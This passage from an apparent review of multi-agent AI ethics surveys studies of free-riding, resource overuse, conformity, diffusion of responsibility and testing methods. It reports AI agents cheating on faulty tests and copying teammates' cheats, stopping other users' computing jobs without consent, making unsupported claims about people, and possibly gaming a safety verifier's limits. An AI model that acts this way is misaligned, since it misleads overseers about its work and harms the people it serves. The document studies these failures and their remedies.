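| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 5 |

In an earlier experiment with people, participants contributed 18.3 on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished, so free-riding was profitable. o1-mini's written reasoning included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff where no sanctions existed. All seven agents were copies of the same model, so they all reasoned this way and earned about 40 tokens a round, compared with 52 for full cooperation.

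The title overstates the finding. Most of the free-riding comes from o1-mini and o1-preview, and o1-preview was run only once. By contrast, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, though its high-reasoning setting was also run only once. In MoralSim, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored only 7 points below its ordinary one, while two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 54 points.

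The agents' labels also changed every round, so none of them could build a reputation. In ALIGN, strong reasoning models cooperated only when it benefited them. o1-mini's behaviour here fits that pattern, so the failure was mainly one of incentives.

### "What if everyone did this?"

Considering a moral question sometimes changes what agents do. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested one such question in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everybody took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses.

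If the lake holds h tons and the agents take x in total, the stock next month is 2(h − x), up to the limit. It does not shrink as long as

$$2(h-x)\ge h,\quad\text{or}\quad x\le \frac{h}{2}$$

In the fishing game, each agent can take 10 tons a month from a full lake without ever depleting it. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this game and two similar ones. Across the three games, GPT-4o kept the resource from running out for all 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Ten of the other twelve models never did.

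The remedy was universalisation, an idea from Immanuel Kant's ethics. An agent that wants to take 20 tons would reason as follows:

1. It states its plan as a policy: "Take 20 tons."
2. It imagines that all five agents follow the policy, for a total of 100 tons.
3. It sees that this would empty the lake.
4. It rejects the policy for itself too, since it has no special claim to an exception.

The second step matters because one greedy agent does limited damage. If it takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each, 40 tons remain and the stock recovers to 80. An agent that considered only its own effect could therefore justify taking more than its share every month.

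Piatti and colleagues put much less than this into the prompt. They told each agent the sustainable limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. With this warning, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The prompt gave agents the results of the first three steps, including the arithmetic, but omitted the fourth, moral step.

A replication supports the suspicion that much of the warning's effect came from its arithmetic. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) ran the fishing game again with more models. Without the warning, five GPT-4o mini agents took exactly 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. They split the catch equally, so they lacked foresight rather than fairness. With the warning, they took 10 tons each and lasted all 12 months. GPT-4o lasted 12 months either way, but the warning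 raised each agent's total catch from 71 tons to 116. Telling a cautious agent the limit would make it fish more, whereas an appeal to conscience hardly would. Neither study separated the two effects by giving agents the limit without the "everyone", or the question without the limit.

DeepSeek-V3, one of the least moral models in MoralSim, kept the lake healthy without any warning, while GPT-4o mini, the most moral, ruined it. An agent that thinks ahead benefits from looking after the lake, but agents never benefited from being honest with MoralSim's programmed opponents, so doing well in one test is weak evidence that a model will do well in the other.

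*Kant-Q* (2026) builds universalisation into a learning algorithm instead of a prompt. The algorithm learns one action for all agents, and in the fishing game each agent catches 120 tons over the year, the most the lake can sustain. This suits identical agents, but agents that differ, such as a haulier with one truck and a haulier with fifty, would first have to agree on what counts as the same action.

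Newer models still have trouble managing the lake. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a harsher version where an agent drops out permanently if it can't meet its need for 7 tons a round. The lake could yield 50 tons a round and the five agents needed only 35, yet more than a quarter of the communities failed to last 12 rounds. No agent starved in 52.5% of runs. That figure rose to 75% when agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Several of the eight models are small, so the results may understate what the best current models can do.

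### Moral verdicts in groups

Rehm's agents also faced a lake that shrank until it could feed only four of them. They often proposed laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. In a controlled test, an expulsion law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% when the removal would take effect later. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap. Agents approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time, depending on a single sentence in the prompt.

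Discussion can also change a model's moral judgment. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model answered alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself, which discussed the question for six rounds and tried to agree.

When the harm was direct, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. All six models shifted in this direction, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch.

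Human groups shift the same way because they pay more attention to consequences. Some models seemed to shift because of less regard for moral rules, others because of more equal concern for strangers and friends. Copies of a model add no new knowledge to a discussion, so the shift must come from the exchange or from the extra rounds of thought. A useful control would be one agent that reconsiders its own answer six times.

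Whether agents answer at once or in turn also affects their moral judgments. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) covers more than 30,000 debates between three leading models on everyday dilemmas. GPT-4.1 changed its answer least when all the agents answered at once, but conformed most when they took turns.

The agents had nothing to gain from either answer in the debates, so these are changes in moral judgement. Becoming more utilitarian isn't necessarily an error, since some philosophers would call it progress, but a verdict that depends on who speaks first is unreliable under any moral theory. If A consults several agents about a load of acid, it should collect their answers before they see each other's.

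### How cheating spreads

Agents that work together also see how the others behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to cheat on the test.

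When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the detailed results come from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat most may depend on the setting.

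The record could encourage cheating in two ways. It gives permission, because the word "accepted" suggests that the rule doesn't really apply, and it supplies a method, because it shows code that passes. Vaid found evidence for both:

- Telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, before they had seen any cheat.
- Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.
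- Most agents still copied a cheat marked "rejected".

The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheat in each and let every agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread was not permanent.

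This is mainly a failure of incentives. The agents had the rule in their instructions, but the automatic check rewarded those who broke it, like an assessment rule that gives a good mark for a bad act. The other agents learned from those rewards. If a port's computer accepts B's false cargo forms, language-model agents that can see the log may start to file similar ones.

### When safety is nobody's job

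A team can also do harm without any member breaking a rule. In the main task of *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but they could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs $1,445 a patient on average.

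The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager that divided it among eight coders running on the same model. The teams built more dangerous programs. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most 5 for two less capable models.

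More capable models are not always worse in teams. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview lost only 3 points in a team, while the other four models lost 12 to 17. A builder therefore can't predict a team's conduct from how the model behaves on its own or from how a team behaves on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. The estimated safety gap shrinks by 84% after accounting for whether anyone tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

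That figure needs some caution because the behaviour was labelled by another language model that was given each run's outcome beforehand, although it had to support its labels with quotations. The same explanation fitted the recommender results less well, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The failure came from how the work was organised, because the same model acted more safely when it did the whole job itself. Each coder did what the manager asked. In a dispatch office organised this way, the agent that books trucks might see acid mentioned in a message and assume the agent in charge of forms will deal with it.

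### One agent for each user

Those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for something scarce. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table shows results for two Claude models when the team's agents could send messages.

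| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, against the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of merged changes, against the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

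In a fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and this was more common in larger teams. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts in most of the cases Opus 5 missed.

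Most of this is poor organisation, but some of the conduct is harder to excuse. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than similar runs without it, so a builder who looks only at the total score would reward it. In the group orders, Opus 5 agents made claims about people without evidence in 58% of runs. A language model identified both kinds of conduct, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its labels against human ones.

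### Which remedies worked

The three studies tested several remedies, often with different results in different settings.

| Remedy | Where it helped | Where it did little |
|---|---|---|
| Put one agent in charge | Sepsis: 26 points more cases caught. Computing budget: better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, if told to rank jobs by value | Group orders: 47% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try, against 45% without it |
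| Let agents talk | Computing budget: 30% of the best possible value for Opus 5, against 7% in silence | Clinic: Opus 5's agents did better in silence |
| Give written guidance | Clinic: success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 | Sepsis: a safety document alone helped only modestly |
| Review the work | None of these tests | Sepsis: no reliable gain, even from reviews focused on safety. Cheating: 34% of agents cheated although a reviewer rejected nearly every cheat |
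| Have honest agents post warnings | Cheating: 76% cheated with no warning, 15% after one and 3% after two | Cheating already marked "accepted": 82% still cheated after a warning |

In the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy combined a safety document with a safety lead who had the authority to change any part of the program. This raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help, which is what diffusion of responsibility would predict.

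A lead did not help with group orders because the agent placing the order often did so before reading the special request. When the platform blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try.

The clinic comparison was unfair to the coordinator. The team beat the coordinator's score of 84% after its agents were told not to put off urgent patients, but the coordinator's score comes from runs without those instructions, which might have helped it just as much.

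For cheating, the timing of a correction matters more than its accuracy. If a reviewer rejects a cheat but leaves the code visible, everyone can still see how to do it. Vaid did not test removing rejected cheats from the record, which seems the obvious next step.

Hauliers with different owners can't simply appoint a safety lead, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may not have one. A freight platform can still refuse a booking until the agent making it has read the messages about the load, whoever owns the agent.

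## Testing a society of agents

A designer can prove that an agent follows its rules, test it against other agents, or run it many times and count its failures. The designers of half the systems in a leading survey of machine ethics did none of these.

### How designers have evaluated moral machines

Tolmeijer and colleagues classified 49 papers on machines with built-in ethics by how the designers evaluated the machines. The classification has 50 entries because one paper appears twice.

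| Evaluation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Test against people's judgements or against laws | 15 |
| Formal proof | 9 |
| Both a test and a proof | 1 |
| Only worked examples, or a remark that the results look reasonable | 14 |
| None | 11 |

GenEth counts as tested because ethicists judged its answers. Arkin's governor and the Robin Hood program by Cointe and colleagues are illustrated only with worked examples, and the HERA paper that the survey covers includes no evaluation.

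Designers judged six of the 16 tested systems against ordinary people's answers, five against experts' answers, one against both and four against laws. Each standard has a weakness. Most people once accepted slavery, experts disagree with each other, and the law permits most lies. Tolmeijer and colleagues think these weaknesses matter less than they seem to, because people agree about most everyday cases. Hidden acid is one of those cases, so A's owner could test A on it without settling a philosophical dispute.

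Later reviews show little improvement. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, found that nearly half the papers on top-down designs, which start from written rules or principles, contain no evaluation, not counting worked examples. By the same standard, 15 of the 30 top-down entries in the earlier survey had none. The two surveys share many papers, so this comparison could hide some recent progress. Most designs that learn from data do include an evaluation.

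Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that few research teams working on agents that learn from rewards used the same test settings. The only tests that several teams had adopted were on the fair sharing of resources. Most teams compared their agents with agents that had no ethics. This comparison is weak because an agent that beats a selfish one may still be worse than another ethical design, and finding out requires testing both in the same setting.

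Language models have been tested much more, but the tests are narrow. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of these models. Sixty-six use fixed cases, two let the model act in a changing situation, and all but one score the model's verdicts. Only three examine whether a model notices that it needs more information, and only one makes the model find the morally relevant facts for itself. The survey's search ended in July 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 experiments on teams of agents.

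### Checking every state of a model

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster published a method for proving things about an agent's ethical choices in 2016. One of their applications was an unmanned aircraft that has to follow the rules of the air. The method works as follows:

1. The designer ranks the agent's ethical principles by how serious it is to break them, and labels each plan with the principles it would break.
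2. The agent uses a plan that breaks no principle if it has one. Otherwise it uses the plan whose breach is least serious.
3. A program called a model checker runs the agent on every combination of inputs that the model allows, and follows every path that results.
4. At each state, the checker tests a property such as "the agent never uses a plan when it believes that a more ethical one is available". If the property fails, the checker reports the steps that led there.

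Suppose A's booking decision depends on four yes-or-no beliefs: whether the load is hazardous, whether the form declares it, whether another haulier is free and whether the deadline is today. These give 16 states. A programmer has added an exception for emergencies that makes A book undeclared acid when the deadline is today and no other haulier is free, so the fault appears in only one state. A tester who tries five different states at random will miss it 69% of the time, but a model checker will always find it.

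The proof covers what the agent does given its beliefs, so a false cargo form can still mislead A. It also takes the ranking of principles as given. Zhong and colleagues add that the proof depends on how well the property is specified, and that the program may still have faults at a lower level of control.

A property can also hold for every choice without ensuring a good outcome. In 2015 Dennis and two colleagues checked a program for a robot that keeps people from falling into a hole. The property was that the robot never picks an action it predicts will end in a fall if it predicts that another would prevent one. The program reproduced a design by Alan Winfield's group, which had tested it on real robots, with other robots standing in for people. When two of these stand-ins approached the hole at once, the rescuer sometimes kept switching between them, and in 14 of 33 runs both fell in,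 even though each choice could have been reasonable when the robot made it.

Adding other agents makes the checking much harder. Five agents with 16 states each have about a million joint states, and ten have about a trillion. A language model has no short list of states to check, though a designer can still verify a fixed rule that blocks some of its actions. Proof therefore works best for small, rule-based parts of an agent.

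### The art-appraisal competitions

Researchers built the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed to make comparisons that a proof about one agent cannot settle, such as which of two trust models works better with strangers. They held international competitions on it in 2006, 2007 and 2008.

Each entrant appraises paintings for clients, who pay a fixed fee. Paintings come from different eras, and an appraiser knows some eras better than others. It can buy opinions from its rivals and, for much less, ask one rival about another's reputation. As Sen and colleagues describe the rules, the typical error of an opinion is

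$$s=\left(s^*+\frac{\alpha}{c_g}\right)t$$

where t is the painting's true value, s* reflects the appraiser's ignorance of the era, c_g is the amount put into producing the opinion, and α sets how much that amount matters. Take a painting worth 10,000, with s* = 0.1 and α = 0.5. An opinion that costs 50 to produce has a typical error of 1,100, and one that costs 5 has a typical error of 2,000. A seller can therefore cheat by doing careless work, and the buyer finds out only when the simulation reveals the true value. Appraisers with smaller errors then get more clients in the next round.

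The appraiser with the most money wins. In 2006 the winner was IAM, built at the University of Southampton by a team that included Luke Teacy, who also worked on TRAVOS. The team said the name stood for "intelligent, abstemious and moral" because the agent built statistical models of its rivals, spent little on opinions and answered honestly when rivals asked for help. IAM's win shows that an honest agent could succeed, but not that honesty or a good trust model was the reason. Because agents were scored on money, thrift alone might have been enough.

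The small reward for accuracy that Sen and colleagues criticised comes from the rule for allotting clients. Each appraiser's share is in proportion to

$$\delta_a=1-\frac{\epsilon_a}{\sum_b \epsilon_b}$$

where ε_a is appraiser a's average error and the sum covers all appraisers. With many appraisers, each one's share of the total error is tiny, so every δ is close to 1. An appraiser that never made a mistake would get 12.5% more clients than each of nine equally fallible rivals, but only 1% more than each of 99. The single fixed fee also left out sellers like Kerr and Cohen's, who were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones.

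A shared testbed can rank agents fairly under its own rules and still reward the wrong behavior. Builders should work out what a perfect agent would earn before they interpret the ranking.

### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a similar competition for language-model agents, held in 2024. Entrants wrote the program around the model, which could add a memory, do calculations or organise what the model read. They did not choose the model itself, so a larger budget could not buy a better one.

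The agents acted in five kinds of story:

- friends choose a pub, though they have different favourites;
- buyers and sellers haggle over prices;
- villages negotiate the beginnings of a common state;
- workers decide whether to take collective action;
- contestants on a reality show play games against each other.

Another program, the "game master", decided what happened when an agent tried to do something. The contest ran each scenario in one of two modes. In resident mode, most of the characters ran the entrant's program and a few followed a different strategy, which tested whether the group could hold out against uncooperative outsiders. In visitor mode, the entrant's agent joined a majority that followed a different strategy and had to work out the group's conventions. Entrants practised on public scenarios, but the final ranking used new ones. The five best agents then played each other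 to decide the winner.

Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but much worse when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues conclude that the agents' cooperation did not carry over reliably to new situations. The contest used models from 2024, so current ones may score higher.

The held-out scenarios and the two modes are better than anything in the older tests of moral machines. However, the designers chose stories in which cooperation was the right answer, and scored agents by how many characters cooperated. Hauliers who agreed to hide acid would score well. A test of moral conduct needs some scenarios in which the agent should refuse to cooperate, and a score that accounts for harm to outsiders.

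### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester offers A the chance to hide hazardous cargo many times, and A always declares it. If A's true rate of violations were p, the chance of n clean trials in a row would be (1 − p)^n, provided the trials are independent. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a rate of 1% would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time:

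$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

At 95% confidence, 299 trials without a violation are enough to show a violation rate below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995, and a single violation raises the requirement for 1% from 299 trials to 473. Short records prove very little. Agent C has been on time for both of its jobs, which supports only a late rate below 78%.

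Even a violation rate just below 1% may be too high. A platform that handles 100,000 hazardous loads a year could have almost 1,000 violations.

Agents that copy one another do not provide independent trials. Suppose a tester runs 30 teams of ten agents, and in each team nine agents copy the first. The log then contains 300 clean results but only 30 separate decisions, which support a rate below 9.5%. The copying in Vaid's experiments suggests how misleading the count of 300 could be. A tester studying copying should therefore count teams instead of agents and start each team with an empty record. Fifty-nine clean teams support a rate below 5% for teams like those.

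Agents can be correlated without seeing each other, because copies of one model that read nearly the same prompt tend to make the same mistake. The tester therefore also has to vary the cases. The calculation applies only to the kinds of case tested. If A declares cargo whenever the bonus for hiding it is 50 euros, 299 such trials don't show what it will do when the bonus is 5,000.

### A test in four stages

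A builder can combine these methods in stages, starting with those that need the fewest resources, and fix each failure before going on. The thresholds in the table are suggestions, and a platform that carries acid may need stricter ones.

| Stage | Measure | Sign of failure | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdicts | Share of hidden hazards that the agent finds; share of its acts that match its own verdicts | It books a load that it has judged wrong, or changes its verdict when only the wording changes | The agent's owner, who chose its rules |
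| Pairs | Payoffs to both agents; harm to outsiders; share of partners judged correctly | It keeps helping a cheat, betrays an honest partner or condemns an honest mistake | The developer who built its trust and moral reasoning |
| Mixed populations | Cheats' profit against honest agents' profit; jobs that go to honest newcomers; cheating among agents that have seen a cheat and agents that have not | Cheating pays better than honesty, newcomers get no work or cheating spreads | The platform's operator, who controls names, records and admission |
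| Changed rules and stakes | Violations before and after each change; time taken to follow a new rule | Violations rise with the reward, or agents keep to a repealed rule | The official who approved the change |

To test single verdicts, the tester should give A the raw messages, forms and prices for a load and leave A to find the acid. A then judges the booking and makes it, so the tester can compare A's judgment with its action. If part of A is a fixed set of rules, a model checker can cover that part completely.

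In paired tests, A meets an honest haulier, one that always cheats, one whose truck breaks down and one that turns dishonest halfway through. The tester knows what each partner did and believed, which A's owner would rarely know in a real market. The tester can therefore check whether A's ethical image of a partner is accurate, which Boissier and colleagues did not do in their simulated asset market.

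The mixed population should use several language models and both of Concordia's modes. Its cheats need to plan ahead, praise each other and return under new names. The same runs should include honest newcomers, because the easiest way to keep cheats out is to refuse every stranger, and a test without honest newcomers would reward that.

In the last stage, the tester changes one thing at a time. The tester might raise the bonus for hiding cargo tenfold, have the platform announce a final round, or ban a chemical that was legal the day before. In some runs, the tester should also let the agents propose changes, to see whether they vote to remove a rule that protects somebody outside the group.

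An agent should repeat all four stages when its owner changes the underlying model. The operator also needs to repeat the population stage when many new kinds of agents join, since earlier results came from a different mix of agents.

### Checks after release

Testing ends before the agents start work, so recent proposals add controls that operate while they act. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose a public "governance graph" for markets in which language-model agents decide how much to produce. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) proposes an independent verifier that checks each command before it reaches a building's equipment.

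In Ghoroghi's example, agents try to save power in an office on a hot afternoon. A protected rule caps the temperature in occupied rooms at 28°C. The first plan would bring the top floor to 27.5°C, but the verifier's forecasts can be wrong by 1.2°C, so the temperature could reach 28.7°C and the verifier rejects the plan. A milder plan peaks at 26.7°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the verifier accepts it 28 seconds after the rejection. Changing an ordinary rule, such as the usual comfort range, requires only the parties' recorded consent. A change to a protected rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a person's approval.

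The numbers are illustrative, and Ghoroghi has not tested the system on a real building. Still, the idea would suit a port, where a barrier could stay shut unless sensor readings match the cargo form. That would catch some false forms that a proof about A's beliefs cannot.

The verifier also needs testing. Thermometers record the heat if it wrongly allows a plan, but a refused plan is never carried out, so auditors have to replay it in a more detailed model to check whether the refusal was wrong. Agents may also learn to submit plans just inside the limit. Ghoroghi suggests capping the number of resubmissions and penalising agents whose results are repeatedly near the edge of the forecast error.

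Harm can occur even when every agent follows its rules. Ghoroghi would require the rules to name in advance who pays for it. This might be the building's owner, the verifier's maintainer, the agents' vendors or a fund that charges agents by use. An operator can be compensated later for a wrongful refusal, but an occupant who overheats or a dock worker burned by acid is injured before any compensation, so Ghoroghi puts the limits that protect people among the rules that are hardest to change.
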